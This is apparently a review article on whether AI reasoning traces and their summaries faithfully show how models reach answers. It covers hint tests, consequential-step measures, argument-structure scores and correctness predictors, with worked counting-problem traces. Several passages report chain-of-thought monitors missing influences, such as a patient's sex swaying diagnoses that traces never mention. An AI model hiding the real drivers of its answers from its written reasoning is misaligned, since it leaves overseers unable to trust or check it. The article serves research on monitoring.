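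Advantage doesn't show whether a step is logically necessary. The solution depends on there being 33 multiples of 3, but if the model calculates this on every rerun, step 2 has an advantage of about zero. A positive advantage also doesn't mean that a step is right. In trace B, a step that makes the model more likely to answer 47 has a positive advantage because 47 is that trace's final answer. Du and colleagues also calculate advantage using the correct answer, and the same step could have a negative advantage by that measure.

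Fifty reruns give only a rough estimate. The researchers calculate that comparing two neighbouring points can, in the worst case, reliably detect only changes of about 0.28 or more. They therefore assume that the probability stays level between occasional jumps, which lets them pool the reruns on either side of a possible jump. They call a step consequential if there is at least a 95 per cent probability that it changed the chance of the final answer by more than 0.1, and they can locate the jump at that single step. The assumption that the probability stays level between jumps is only approximately true. When the probability climbs gradually over several steps, the method may wrongly credit one of them.

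Most of the results come from three small Qwen3 models, with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, working on 180 mathematics problems with thinking mode off. Consequential steps were rare, making up 1.8 per cent of all steps in the main test of the smallest model. On easier problem sets, fewer responses contained any consequential step, presumably because the model was likely to reach its answer whatever it wrote.

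One geometry trace contains two similar-looking self-checks. The first is about a possible error in the problem setup and ends with a decision to check again. It had no effect on the probability of the model's final answer. The second is about a possible error in the coordinates given to point A. It exposed a wrong sign and raised the probability from about 52 to 94 per cent. A summary made of step labels would probably label both as reflection, and a prose summary might merge them into "double-checks the setup".

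Du and colleagues also combined their measure with a hint test. They gave the smallest model, this time with its thinking mode on, 100 stories in which the community strongly agreed that the author was in the wrong, and added a cue suggesting the opposite. The model agreed with the cue's verdict 37 per cent of the time without the cue and 95 per cent with it. Adding the cue also reduced the share of responses with at least one consequential step from 58 to 15 per cent. The cue had often decided the answer before the model wrote anything. A trace can therefore pass the hint test by mentioning the cue, even if none of its steps affected the answer.

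### Picking out the consequential steps by reading

Someone who summarizes a trace has to choose which steps to keep, usually by reading it. Du and colleagues tested whether other models could identify the consequential steps from the trace. The judges, Qwen models with up to 32 billion parameters, rated each step's advantage from −1 to 1, and the researchers scored them on how well their ratings ranked consequential steps above the rest. Random guessing would score about 0.02, roughly the share of steps that are consequential.

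Even a perfect judge couldn't score 1, because the labels come from a limited number of reruns. The researchers estimated a realistic maximum, which they call the noise ceiling, by using half of the reruns to predict the labels from the other half. The best judge beat random guessing but scored about a ninth of the ceiling on one set of problems and a sixth on another.

Training the judges on measured examples helped much more with incorrect responses than with correct ones. The trained judges scored 0.28 to 0.30 on responses with a wrong final answer, where the ceiling was about 0.6, and 0.065 to 0.10 on responses with a right answer, where the ceiling was 0.51 to 0.64. When they selected only the 0.5 per cent of steps they were most confident about, 55 to 60 per cent of their choices in incorrect responses were consequential, compared with 8 to 16 per cent in correct responses. The figure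 for incorrect responses was about the highest possible given the noise.

Du and colleagues suggest two reasons. In incorrect responses, the consequential step is often the one where the model states its final answer, which is easy to find. Obvious mistakes may also be easier to recognise than the step that leads to a right answer. In trace A, a judge would have to identify step 7 as the turning point and pass over the more impressive-looking check in step 9.

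A summariser that selects steps by how important they look could therefore leave out the step that decided the answer, even if it accurately reported every step it kept. This is an inference from the judges' results, since nobody in the study wrote summaries. It might not hold for the much larger models most people use, or for stronger judges.

Other research has mixed results on how model size affects faithfulness. Duzan and Cooper Stickland cite 2023 work by Lanham and colleagues in which faithfulness often declined as models became more capable. Young found almost no relationship between size and faithfulness. *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* (2026) reports that larger models rely more on their written steps, regardless of post-training method.

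### The dispute over reading traces as thinking

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, think the search for faithful traces starts from a mistake. They accept that producing text before an answer improves the answer, but they object to treating that text as showing how the model reached it. They urge other researchers to use the neutral term "intermediate tokens" instead of "reasoning" or "thinking".

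Their first argument is that developers typically reward a model for a correct final answer and ignore the text it wrote before it, so training doesn't directly reward a true account of how the model reached the answer. The text resembles human working because the model learned from human writing. When DeepSeek-R1 writes "aha", the only change by the next forward pass is one more token in the text, though a reader may imagine a sudden insight.

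Kambhampati and colleagues cite experiments in which training on incorrect traces did little harm to accuracy, or even improved it. They also report that when DeepSeek retrained an early model that mixed English and Chinese in its traces, the traces became easier to read but the answers became less accurate.

They offer another way to think about the tokens, which they describe as speculative. For a task T, some extra text E is useful if

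P(the model solves T | it reads T and E) > P(the model solves T | it reads T alone)

The inequality can hold even if E makes no sense to a person. On this view, the model has learned to add helpful text to its own prompt, and that text may resemble an explanation only by accident.

Kambhampati and colleagues reject only the idea that end users can interpret the tokens. They do not object to studying how the tokens help the model, and the group's *Beyond Semantics* (2025) allows that such analysis of a network's internals may well succeed. They distinguish the raw tokens from the summaries that companies display, and regard the summaries as explanations written after the fact. When people need to trust an answer, the group recommends verifying the answer itself.

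Nwadike and colleagues reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They argue that because a model has to write down its intermediate results to solve a hard problem, an observer can inspect, check or reuse them. This argument establishes that the written tokens can carry the computation, but not that a reader's interpretation of them matches how the model uses them. William Merrill, whose theorem supports the argument, told Quanta Magazine for its 2026 essay *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* that nothing guarantees a chain of thought will be meaningful.

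Researchers still dispute whether a reader can tell from the ordinary meaning of the text how it affects the answer. In the experiment by Hao and colleagues, inserting a sentence about avoiding Einstein made the models avoid Einstein, which suggests that a reader can. The success of training on incorrect traces supports the opposing view of Kambhampati and colleagues. But neither result shows what happens in an ordinary trace, where nobody has inserted a sentence or scrambled the training data.

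Much of the sceptical evidence also comes from small or specially trained models. Every researcher the magazine interviewed accepted that failures on some reasoning tasks, especially in smaller open models, may not occur in the latest systems. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI dismissed earlier critical results from Apple as caused by a training quirk that models from GPT-5.5 onwards don't have. Those results were about how well the models solve problems, so even if Bubeck is right, the traces of newer models could still be unfaithful.

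Bubeck also said that OpenAI had released the chain of thought behind its model's solution to a well-known mathematical problem. The company had instead released a rewritten summary, which two human experts produced with the help of another OpenAI model. The mathematics can be right either way, but readers can't use the summary to check how closely the model's own working matched its proof.

Supporters of reading traces can also cite work on making them more faithful. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) treats a trace as faithful when the information that determines the answer passes through the trace rather than going directly from the prompt to the answer. Training that encourages this gave promising results, but it is hard to tell whether such training improves faithfulness or only the score on one measure of it. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*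 (2026) warns that gains on one measure may not carry over to others.

Users of commercial models have little evidence about whether a trace shows how the answer was produced. According to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), no leading developer publishes a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests. Anthropic and OpenAI each report some, but their methods and reporting differ.

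### When the model needs its trace

Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued in a 2025 paper, which preceded their legibility and coverage scales, for trusting traces only on problems the model can't solve without them. In most hint tests, the model can settle on the hinted answer without writing anything, so the trace may be a justification it adds afterwards. If the model can't reach the answer without the trace, the trace can't be just a later justification, and they expected such traces to be informative.

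Later evidence supports this only in part. In one test by Duzan and Cooper Stickland, a monitor detected 12 per cent of the choices that irrelevant details had influenced. It detected 51 per cent after they rewrote the details so that a model had to connect several scattered facts to use them.

In the clearest counterexample, *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (October 2026), Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B descriptions of patients with thyroid conditions and looked at cases where it had less than a 1 per cent chance of giving the correct diagnosis without a trace. They removed one detail at a time to see how much the model relied on it. The patient's sex influenced at least 19 per cent of the correct responses in these cases, and a note that the patient might be taking the hormone thyroxine influenced at least 24 per cent. The model almost never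 wrote that either detail had influenced its answer.

When the researchers instead added the missing detail just after the model had settled on its answer, the effect was only about 7 per cent as large for sex and 14 per cent as large for the thyroxine note. Most of the influence therefore came through the reasoning the model needed to write, so these traces weren't justifications for a diagnosis it had already made. A reader could have followed all of that reasoning without learning that the patient's sex had affected it.

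The study tested models of up to 31 billion parameters on harmless tasks such as diagnosis and guessing an athlete's sport. Bürger and colleagues still expect a trace to reveal an influence if working it out takes the model enough consecutive forward passes. If they are right, a trace of the counting problem is more likely to show how the model dealt with "but not both", which takes several steps, than whether a friend's passing remark tipped it towards 41.

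## Measuring the quality of reasoning from its outline

Even when a summary describes a trace accurately and the trace shows exactly how the model reached its answer, the reasoning can be bad. Inferring that an answer is right from a good summary therefore requires a third premise, that the reasoning is good. Someone who has only an outline of the steps can rarely test that premise.

Reasoning can be good in some respects and bad in others. The table applies five standards to the two solutions of the counting problem.

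| Standard | What it requires | Trace A (answers 41) | Trace B (answers 47) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True premises | The starting facts are right | Met: 33, 20 and 6 are right | Met: the same three counts |
| Valid steps | Each step follows from earlier ones | Step 6 fails, but step 7 withdraws it | The sum is right, but 47 doesn't follow as the answer |
| Relevance | The steps bear on the question | Met from step 7 onwards | Steps 5 to 7 answer a different question |
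| Completeness | No necessary step is missing | Met | No step removes the multiples of 15 |
| Economy | No effort goes to waste | Steps 5 and 6 belong to an abandoned attempt | Step 6 adds nothing |

An outline here means a structured summary that gives each step's role, and perhaps its links to other steps, but not its content. Nobody could fill in this table from outlines of the two traces, because both traces contain a restatement, some calculation, a look back at earlier work and an answer. A reader needs the numbers and the wording of the question to judge the first four standards. Economy is the standard an outline comes closest to recording, because an outline can show that a line of reasoning led nowhere.

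Step 6 of trace B is a check that could not have exposed the mistake. Suppose the model counts the multiples of 15 again, gets six and keeps 47 as its answer. It would have got six whether or not its formula suited the question. Trying the formula on the numbers from 1 to 15 would have exposed the mistake, because the formula gives 5 + 3 − 1 = 7, but only six of those numbers qualify. In an outline with a single label for checking, the useless check and the useful one would look the same.

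### How researchers make an outline

Most methods split the trace into steps, label each step, link the steps and count the results. ReasoningFlow, by Lee and colleagues, does all four, using eight labels for steps and fourteen kinds of link.

The researchers usually treat a sentence as one step, but split it when its parts serve different purposes. For example, "Therefore, x should be 17, but I should double-check" becomes a reasoning step followed by a plan. A model labels all the steps in one pass, then picks, for each step, the smallest set of earlier steps a reader would need to judge it. Finally, the researchers count patterns such as a reasoning step with a "verify" arrow to a plan.

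Four of the researchers annotated 31 traces by hand, which contain about 2,100 steps. Gemini models then annotated another 1,260 traces, which contain about 248,000 steps. These traces came from five models working on competition mathematics, graduate-level science and debate topics.

The human annotators agreed closely on both labels and arrows. They most often disagreed about whether a step was reasoning or something else. One annotator labelled a proposal to use the midpoint formula as reasoning, and the other labelled it as planning. Their agreement doesn't cover the splitting stage, because they all used the same steps, which one person had marked out. Models tended to split the text into smaller steps than people did. Lee and colleagues found that this rarely changed the overall shape of the graph. It could change any measure that divides by the number of steps, such as the failed-step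 fraction.

High agreement also doesn't mean that the labels measure quality. Two annotators could agree that step 6 of trace B is a reflection that approves the wrong answer, 47. The arrows help somewhat, because the scheme uses "support" only for a result that the model derived independently, as in the listing in trace A. But a wrong answer can have support too, since a model could count 27 multiples of 3 alone, 14 multiples of 5 alone and 6 multiples of both, and reach 47 by a second route.

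The graph didn't show which steps were right, so Lee and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Flash to judge whether each reasoning step in the mathematics and science traces was logically correct, given the steps up to two links back. A manual review of 153 steps the model had marked as errors fully confirmed 61 per cent, partly confirmed 19 per cent and rejected 20 per cent. The review didn't cover errors the model had missed.

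When the reasoning models judged their own steps, 78.1 per cent of the steps they approved were correct, compared with 66.2 per cent of those they were uncertain about and 45.6 per cent of those they rejected. A model's approval is therefore some evidence that a step is right, but more than a fifth of the approved steps were wrong. Lee and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which models that went back over a finished solution mostly restated their answer, whether or not it was correct. In Trace B, the model also goes back over its finished solution and mostly restates its answer.

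The arrows describe the argument as a reader would understand it, which may differ from how the model used the text. Lee and colleagues compared the arrows with a measure of how much the model's predictions for one step changed when an earlier step was hidden. This measure predicted the arrows little better than linking each step to the steps just before it.

### Scoring the form of an argument

Kim and Yang (2026), in *TRACE*, try to turn an outline into a quality score. Their paper shares its short title with Chang and Chang's proposal for a record like a flight recorder, but the method is different. It uses six categories from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's account of argument:

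- a claim is what the speaker asserts
- data are the facts behind it
- a warrant connects the data to the claim
- backing supports the warrant
- a qualifier expresses how certain the claim is
- a rebuttal raises an exception or counterargument.

Two more categories come from the psychologist John Flavell's work on how people supervise their own thinking. Monitoring means tracking progress and noticing errors, and evaluation means judging whether the reasoning is right.

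A small language model assigns one or more of these labels to each sentence, or none. The score then combines two quantities:

TRACE = 0.7 × state validity + 0.3 × transition coherence

State validity measures how closely each sentence's labels match a list of approved combinations, such as a claim alone or data with a warrant. A sentence's score is the number of labels it shares with an approved combination, divided by the number that appear in either. A plain claim scores 1, a claim with a qualifier scores 0.5 and monitoring alone scores 0. These scores are averaged over all sentences.

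Transition coherence looks at the move from each labelled sentence to the next:

Transition coherence = ½ × ((good transitions − bad transitions) / all transitions + 1)

For example, moving from data to a claim is good, and moving from one qualifier to another is bad. The table shows scores for the two solutions, using plausible labels and one sentence per step.

| | Trace A | Trace B |
|---|---|---|
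| Labels in order | Four data, two claims, monitoring, claim, evaluation, claim | Four data, claim, evaluation, claim |
| State validity | 9/10 = 0.90 | 7/7 = 1.00 |
| Good, bad and all transitions | 3, 0 and 9 | 2, 0 and 6 |
| Transition coherence | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| TRACE score | 0.83 | 0.90 |

Trace B scores higher than trace A even though its solution is wrong. Trace A loses marks at step 7, where the model notices its mistake, because sentences labelled only as monitoring get no credit for state validity. Labelling the checks in both traces as monitoring would lower the scores to 0.76 for trace A and 0.80 for trace B.

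The labels are only moderately reliable. The classifier's average F1 score was 0.67 on 400 sentences that three researchers had annotated. It did best on qualifiers (0.82), which have obvious verbal cues, and worst on warrants (0.55), which link evidence to conclusions and so matter most to validity.

Kim and Yang nevertheless found a strong relationship between the score and accuracy. They ran seven models on 39 sets of test questions and compared the average score with the share of correct answers for each of the 273 combinations. The correlation was 0.74, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship. Trace length had a correlation of −0.15.

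That result is weaker evidence about a single trace than it may seem, because averages can correlate strongly even when individual scores overlap a great deal. Individual traces with right answers scored only 0.04 to 0.07 higher on average than those with wrong answers, depending on the subject. Difficulty could also explain part of the correlation, since hard questions probably produce both more hesitation and more mistakes. Kim and Yang also chose the good and bad transitions by testing many sets and keeping the one that correlated best with accuracy, so some of the 0.74 may come from that selection.

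They say explicitly that the score doesn't assess factual correctness, and set out the four possible combinations of score and answer.

| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| High score | A sound argument from true premises | A well-formed argument that starts from a false premise or misreads the question |
| Low score | A lucky guess, an answer from memory or hesitant reasoning | Circular or incoherent reasoning |

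Trace B belongs in the top right. Kim and Yang give a real example from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scored 0.86 on a chemistry question about oxygen. The model correctly worked out that oxygen is a weaker oxidant in basic solutions, but wrongly assumed that it reacts faster in acidic ones. It then said it would double-check, but only repeated both claims and declared the answer confirmed. A summary could truthfully report that the model had verified its work and leave out that the check never tested the false assumption.

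The example of a low score with a right answer is less convincing. gpt-oss-20b scored 0.42 on a question about a man with six weeks of psychotic symptoms, although it gave the correct diagnosis. Kim and Yang attribute the answer to recalled knowledge and treat the model's hesitation as a sign of brittle reasoning. But two of the sentences that got no credit for state validity ruled out other diagnoses, as a doctor would be expected to do. One ruled out a diagnosis because nothing stressful had happened, and the other because the symptoms hadn't lasted long enough.

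Kim and Yang rewarded a small DeepSeek model only for its TRACE score, which measures the form of reasoning, and its traces shrank to a single claim with minimal evidence. When they also rewarded length, the model wrote well-structured but irrelevant reasoning. The score was useful only when they also rewarded right answers. Accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems then reached 84.7 per cent, compared with 77.9 per cent when they rewarded only right answers and length.

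### Attaching a truth check to each step

Checking the content of each step makes an outline more informative. *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (Berdoz, Lanzendörfer et al., 2026) does this for 21 kinds of logic puzzle. The researchers convert each trace into a graph of claims, such as "the cell at row 3 and column 4 is 9", with arrows from premises to conclusions. A program that has the rules and the solution then marks each verifiable claim as right or wrong. These marks show how far into the argument the first error occurs, which the outline's labels alone don't show.

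They also define a measure of economy. Imagine one unit of flow that starts out equally divided among the claims that have no premises. It follows the arrows and divides equally wherever they branch. H, the entropy of the flow, is high when it spreads thinly over many claims. If V is the number of claims in the graph and C the smallest number that states the solution, then

efficiency = (log V − H) / (log V − log C)

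Efficiency is 0 when the flow spreads evenly over every claim, and 1 when the flow is as concentrated as it would be if spread evenly over C claims. Two traces from the same model on the same puzzle could both reach the solution, one by a focused route and the other by a diffuse one.

More efficient traces tended to contain a larger share of true claims and to make their first error later. Efficiency did not correlate significantly with length, but longer traces devoted a larger share of their claims to verification. These results suggest that an argument's structure carries some information about its quality. But Berdoz and colleagues could establish this only because they knew from another source which claims were true. A program that can label the claims true or false already has the solution, so the method is better suited to studying how models reason than to checking an answer for a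 user who doesn't know whether it is right.

### Whether the working is there at all

Completeness is especially hard to judge from a summary, because a summary is supposed to leave things out. When a step is missing, a reader can't tell whether the summariser dropped it or the model never wrote it.

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues show in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* that training a model by rewarding only correct final answers can produce traces with little working. They measured two properties of the traces before and after this training.

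The first, causal importance, asks how much the answer depends on the trace. The researchers cut the trace off after each token and calculate the probability that the model gives its original answer. If pₖ is that probability after k tokens and p_T the probability after the complete trace of T tokens, then

causal importance = (1/T) × Σₖ JS(pₖ, p_T)

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two probabilities are equal and grows as they differ more. A model scores 0 if it would give the same answer with the same confidence after any part of its trace. The score mainly tests faithfulness.

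The second, sufficiency, is closer to completeness. The researchers delete the answer from the trace and ask another model, GPT-4o mini, to work it out twice, once from the question and the trace and once from the trace alone. The trace scores 1 if the two answers match and 0 otherwise. They call this a permissive test because a trace can pass with some of the necessary steps missing. It can also pass with a wrong answer. Given only the working in trace B, GPT-4o mini would presumably calculate 33 + 20 − 6 = 47. If it also got 47 when it had the question, trace B would count as sufficient.

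The main experiment trained a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters on 40 reasoning tasks. Accuracy generally improved, but causal importance fell on 19 tasks and sufficiency fell on 17. Both measures rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points. On one task, which required a series of operations on a grid of numbers, the model got better at giving the final grid while its traces were reduced to general plans and partial restatements of the instructions. A summary might report that the model "applies each operation in order" without revealing that the trace never showed the intermediate grids.

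The model apparently didn't need its traces on tasks where both measures ended up low, since it did about 5 percentage points better on them when the researchers trained it to answer directly than when they trained it with a trace. On tasks where at least one measure ended up high, training with a trace was better by 18 points.

Two changes to training reduced the problem. For eight tasks with poor traces, the researchers first trained the model on 64 worked examples from a stronger model. Sufficiency then reached about 0.65 by the end of training, compared with less than 0.1 without the examples. Adding either measure to the reward also improved the traces and left accuracy roughly unchanged. The models were all small and had not previously gone through this kind of training, so larger reasoning models may behave differently.

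Another way to test for missing working is to check whether a trace helps a weaker model solve the problem. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, collected 84,396 traces from 12 open-weight models on mathematics, science and law-school admission questions. They took the traces that had led to right answers and showed two much weaker models increasingly long beginnings of each, up to the full trace. The main measure, transfer utility, is the weaker model's average accuracy over all these beginnings. If a weaker model could solve the counting problem only after seeing step 7 of trace A, it would succeed with four of the ten possible beginnings, and the transfer utility would be 0.4.

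A trace that stated the answer in its first sentence would score very well without containing any reasoning. Roytburg and colleagues therefore added a second measure of whether weaker models first succeed at many different points across a model's traces or mostly at the same one. They also repeated the analysis without partial traces that already contained the right answer, and the models ranked similarly.

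Roytburg and colleagues conclude that the highest-performing models write traces that are less useful to weaker ones. The most accurate model, gpt-oss-120b, got 81 per cent of the questions right but ranked eleventh of 12 for transfer utility, while OpenReasoning-32B got 58 per cent right and ranked second. The pattern is loose, however. The overall correlation between accuracy and transfer utility was −0.39, and Kimi K2 Thinking ranked first for transfer utility with the third-highest accuracy.

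In mathematics, traces with high transfer utility were also easier to grade. When a small model had to pick out traces with planted errors, the ones it flagged were more often the right ones if they came from models that ranked higher on transfer utility. On science questions, this relationship disappeared once the researchers controlled for length, perhaps because the small model didn't know enough science to recognise a false statement.

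A weaker model can reach the right answer from a flawed trace, so transfer utility doesn't establish that every step is valid. It also doesn't cover trace B, because it uses only traces with right answers. Roytburg and colleagues excluded models such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose APIs provide only summaries. They suggest that future work could apply the method to summaries, which would show whether they keep enough of the working to help another model.

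### What outlines are good for

Outlines are much better for describing how models reason than for grading that reasoning. In *Your Thoughts Tell Who You Are*, Chen, Mao and colleagues (2025) had a language model compare pairs of traces and propose features that distinguished the models that wrote them. The language model then looked for those features in other traces, and a simple statistical classifier used the results to guess which of the two models had written each one. When the classifier guessed wrong, the language model proposed more features. Across 12 open-weight models, the classifier was right 80 to 100 per cent of the time when the two models differed substantially in size, family or specialism.

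The features also show differences in strategy that accuracy does not measure. Seed-Coder, a model trained to reason about programming, wrote Python functions to solve problems in 20 per cent of cases on a mathematics test. Qwen3-8B used code-based reasoning in only 2 per cent, where the question contained code. Qwen3-14B and QwQ-32B both got about 98 per cent right on a test of understanding programs, but Qwen3-14B spent more steps trying out examples and QwQ-32B spent more on analysing the inputs.

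Some of these habits affect the answers. In the smallest Qwen3 model's traces on graduate-level science questions, correct answers were associated with checking that a method applied to the problem, and wrong answers with repeating the same evaluation. Chen, Mao and colleagues then had Qwen3 models summarise their own traces as lists of steps, add or remove steps according to these findings, and expand the lists back into full traces. Accuracy rose by 3.3 to 5.7 per cent for three of the four models. For the fourth, Qwen3-1.7B, summarising and re-expanding a trace without edits reduced accuracy, and the edits recovered only part of the loss.

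The label "checks that the method applies" is more informative than "checks", and it describes the step that trace B lacks. But to assign such a label correctly, the annotator has to understand the problem and read the full trace. Annotators therefore have to do more of the judging themselves to produce an outline that reveals more about quality.

Outlines that take less time or money to produce are useful for comparing many traces. Kim and Yang's classifier takes about two seconds per trace on one graphics processor, roughly half as long as a 7-billion-parameter language model acting as a judge. Detailed graphs cost more. Lee and colleagues spent about $2,600 on their 1,260 automatic annotations, or about $2 per trace.

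A graph can also help a reader decide which steps to check. In the reasoning models that Lee and colleagues studied, 79.6 per cent of the erroneous steps had no connection to the final answer, 6.0 per cent contributed to a right answer, and 14.4 per cent led to a wrong one. A reader with limited time should therefore start from the answer and follow the arrows back. In trace B, the arrows lead from 47 back to the calculation 33 + 20 − 6. The reader needs the question to see that this calculation uses the wrong numbers.

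## Predicting whether the answer is correct

The last step in arguing from a good summary to a right answer is to assume that good reasoning makes a right answer likely. The case for structured summaries is strongest here, because some of their statistics predict correctness. If traces with a certain kind of outline usually end in right answers, a reader could use the outline as evidence about the answer without judging the reasoning.

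### The failed-step fraction

The best-supported of these statistics is the failed-step fraction, the share of steps in abandoned attempts. Feng and colleagues (ICML 2026) compared it with trace length and the review ratio across ten models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet drew the graphs with thinking switched off and without seeing the correct answers.

Hard questions tend to produce longer traces, more abandoned attempts and more wrong answers, so a simple correlation could reflect difficulty alone. To rule this out, the researchers generated 16 traces for each of 300 mathematics and 198 science questions and compared only traces of the same question. Let xᵢⱼ be the statistic for trace i of question j, and let yᵢⱼ be 1 if its answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. They calculated the correlation between

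xᵢⱼ − x̄ⱼ and yᵢⱼ − ȳⱼ

where x̄ⱼ and ȳⱼ are the averages for that question. Questions that a model always got right or always got wrong dropped out.

Traces with a lower failed-step fraction were more often right for all ten models, in both subjects. Shorter traces and traces with less review were also more often right for most models, but less consistently. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet on mathematics, however, traces with more review were more often right. The correlations were clearest on hard mathematics questions and mixed on easy ones. Some features that might reassure a reader, such as giving a clear reason for each check, had no consistent relationship with accuracy.

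The researchers also used the statistics to choose answers. They generated 64 traces for each question and kept the one with the lowest failed-step fraction. On the 30 problems of AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, this raised accuracy by roughly 5 to 13 per cent compared with choosing a trace at random. Choosing by length or review ratio usually helped less.

The same rule picks the wrong answer on the counting problem. Trace A has a failed-step fraction of 2/10 and the right answer, 41, while trace B has a fraction of 0 and the wrong answer, 47. Trace B is also shorter and spends a smaller share of its steps on review, so it looks better on all three statistics. This is consistent with the study, which found a tendency across thousands of traces. But someone with a single summary doesn't have 63 other traces to compare it with, and the study gives no threshold below which an answer is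 probably right.

Feng and colleagues tested whether abandoned attempts cause wrong answers or merely accompany them. They took 80 DeepSeek R1 traces and 160 gpt-oss-120b traces with wrong answers and cut each off after a failed attempt. They then had the model continue eight times from each of three versions: with the failed attempt left in, with it deleted, and with it replaced by a short summary. The table shows how often the continuations reached the right answer.

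| Model and attempt | Left in | Deleted | Summarised |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, first failed attempt | 20.9% | 29.4% | 28.1% |
| DeepSeek R1, last failed attempt | 9.7% | 23.8% | 22.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b, first failed attempt | 28.1% | 36.4% | 29.5% |
| gpt-oss-120b, last failed attempt | 16.5% | 27.3% | 25.2% |

Deleting the attempt helped in every case, which suggests that a mistake still influences a model after the model has rejected it. The evidence isn't conclusive, because all the traces had gone wrong somewhere, and deleting any late part of a trace known to fail might improve the outcome, even if that part isn't an abandoned attempt.

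### Predictions from richer outlines

A single fraction leaves out most of the information in the graph. In *Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought*, Banfi, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to predict correctness from the whole graph, including the type and strength of each connection but none of the text. On graduate-level science questions, it classified 65 to 71 per cent of traces correctly, depending on which of three models had written them. Predictions from length alone were right for 58 to 66 per cent. Always guessing the more common outcome would be right at least 50 per cent of the time, so the graph contains some information about correctness, but a limited amount.

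The same kind of network used the graph to classify steps as redundant or not, and was right about two-thirds of the time. It detected only about 8 per cent of the steps that contained an error, such as a miscalculation or an unsupported claim. Banfi and colleagues conclude that redundancy depends on how a step relates to its neighbours, which a graph records, whereas an error usually lies inside the step.

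The network was more useful for choosing between traces. Given five attempts at each of 600 questions, it picked a correct answer 54.5 per cent of the time, compared with 43.2 per cent for an average attempt. A perfect chooser would have reached 68.3 per cent, so the network achieved about 45 per cent of the possible gain.

In *ARBOR*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) separated the reasons for abandoning a line of reasoning. They tracked the state of each puzzle as Qwen3-8B worked on it, so they knew whether an abandoned line could still have led to a solution. When the model left a viable line, it typically wasted about a fifth of the trace elsewhere before returning, if it returned at all. But the odds of a wrong answer were only 1.07 times those for other traces of the same length on the same task. The odds were 10.12 times as high when the model committed to an answer that contradicted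 the puzzle's rules or the model's own results.

These results complicate the case for the failed-step fraction, although the two studies don't measure the same thing. The fraction counts every abandoned step, including those the model was right to abandon. In trace A, the model abandons 47 for a good reason. In trace B, it commits to an answer that breaks the condition "but not both". This failure is far more dangerous, but the failed-step fraction doesn't count it. Li, Wang and colleagues' program detects it by checking the answer against the rules of the puzzle, so the strongest predictor in their study comes close to checking the answer directly.

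Scoring individual steps is also likely to be a poor way to predict whether the answer is right, Lee and colleagues warn, because they found that most erroneous steps never fed into the final answer. They inspected 30 of these steps by hand. In 40 per cent of cases the model had switched to another strategy, and in a third it had noticed and corrected the error.

### The order and timing of steps

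Other predictors use the order of the steps in a model's reasoning. In *The Tell-Tale Trace*, Sourav and Balwani (2026) gave models logic formulas and asked whether any combination of true and false values would satisfy every clause. A separate program supplied the correct answers. They chose formulas that each model solved between 30 and 90 per cent of the time, labelled each sentence of the trace by its role, such as planning or verification, and measured how the roles followed one another.

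They then compared wrong traces from one model with right traces from another on the same formula. The table shows two of these comparisons. Repetition is how often the trace returns to a recent pattern of roles, and variety is how unpredictable the next role is.

| Average per trace | Llama 3 8B, wrong | Qwen3 14B, right | Llama 3 8B, wrong | Llama 3 70B, right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length in characters | 3,294 | 7,936 | 3,555 | 2,284 |
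| Share of sentences that verify | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.61 | 0.64 |
| Repetition | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Variety | 0.58 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.60 |

When the right traces come from Qwen, the wrong traces are much shorter, with more verification, more repetition and less variety. Sourav and Balwani call this premature verification collapse, in which the model settles into repetitive checking before it has explored enough. But when the right traces come from a larger Llama model, the differences in length and verification reverse, and those in repetition and variety almost vanish. Most of the contrast with Qwen may therefore reflect how the two model families write. The researchers accept that the pattern isn't universal. When they compared right and wrong traces from the same model, the consistent difference was more backtracking in the wrong traces, which fits Feng and colleagues' findings.

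The researchers also tested whether these measures could be used to predict errors before the model stated its answer. On formulas set aside for testing, their detector flagged 80.2 per cent of Llama 3 8B's wrong traces and 78.2 per cent of OLMo2 13B's, but only 35.7 per cent of Llama 3 70B's. They don't report how often it flagged right traces, which affects how useful a warning is. If a model is right half the time and the detector flags 80 per cent of its wrong traces and 10 per cent of its right ones, a flagged trace has an 89 per cent chance of being wrong. If the detector instead flags 40 per cent of the right traces, that chance falls to 67 per cent.

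The outlines were more helpful for diagnosing a particular weakness. When no combination of values satisfied the formula, Llama 3 70B usually claimed that one did. In its traces, it tested one candidate after another, when it needed to show that every case led to a contradiction. Prompting it to split the problem into cases and look for contradictions raised its accuracy on a set of these formulas from 13.3 to 85.0 per cent, while asking it to try again gave 10.0 per cent. The researchers already knew that these formulas had no solution, so the experiment shows that an outline can help explain a known failure, but not that a user could have discovered the failure from the outline.

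### What the predictors respond to

A predictor can succeed without using the reasoning. In *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection*, Zollicoffer, Vu and colleagues (2026) tested eight methods that detect wrong responses by comparing ten attempts at the same question. In the FORCE test, they replaced every final answer with the correct one and left the reasoning unchanged. In the REMOVE test, they deleted the steps that announce the answer. In both tests, a response that was originally wrong still counted as wrong.

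FORCE would change the final 47 in trace B to 41 but keep the faulty calculation. A detector that assesses reasoning should still flag the trace as suspicious, while one that relies on the answer would lose its main signal.

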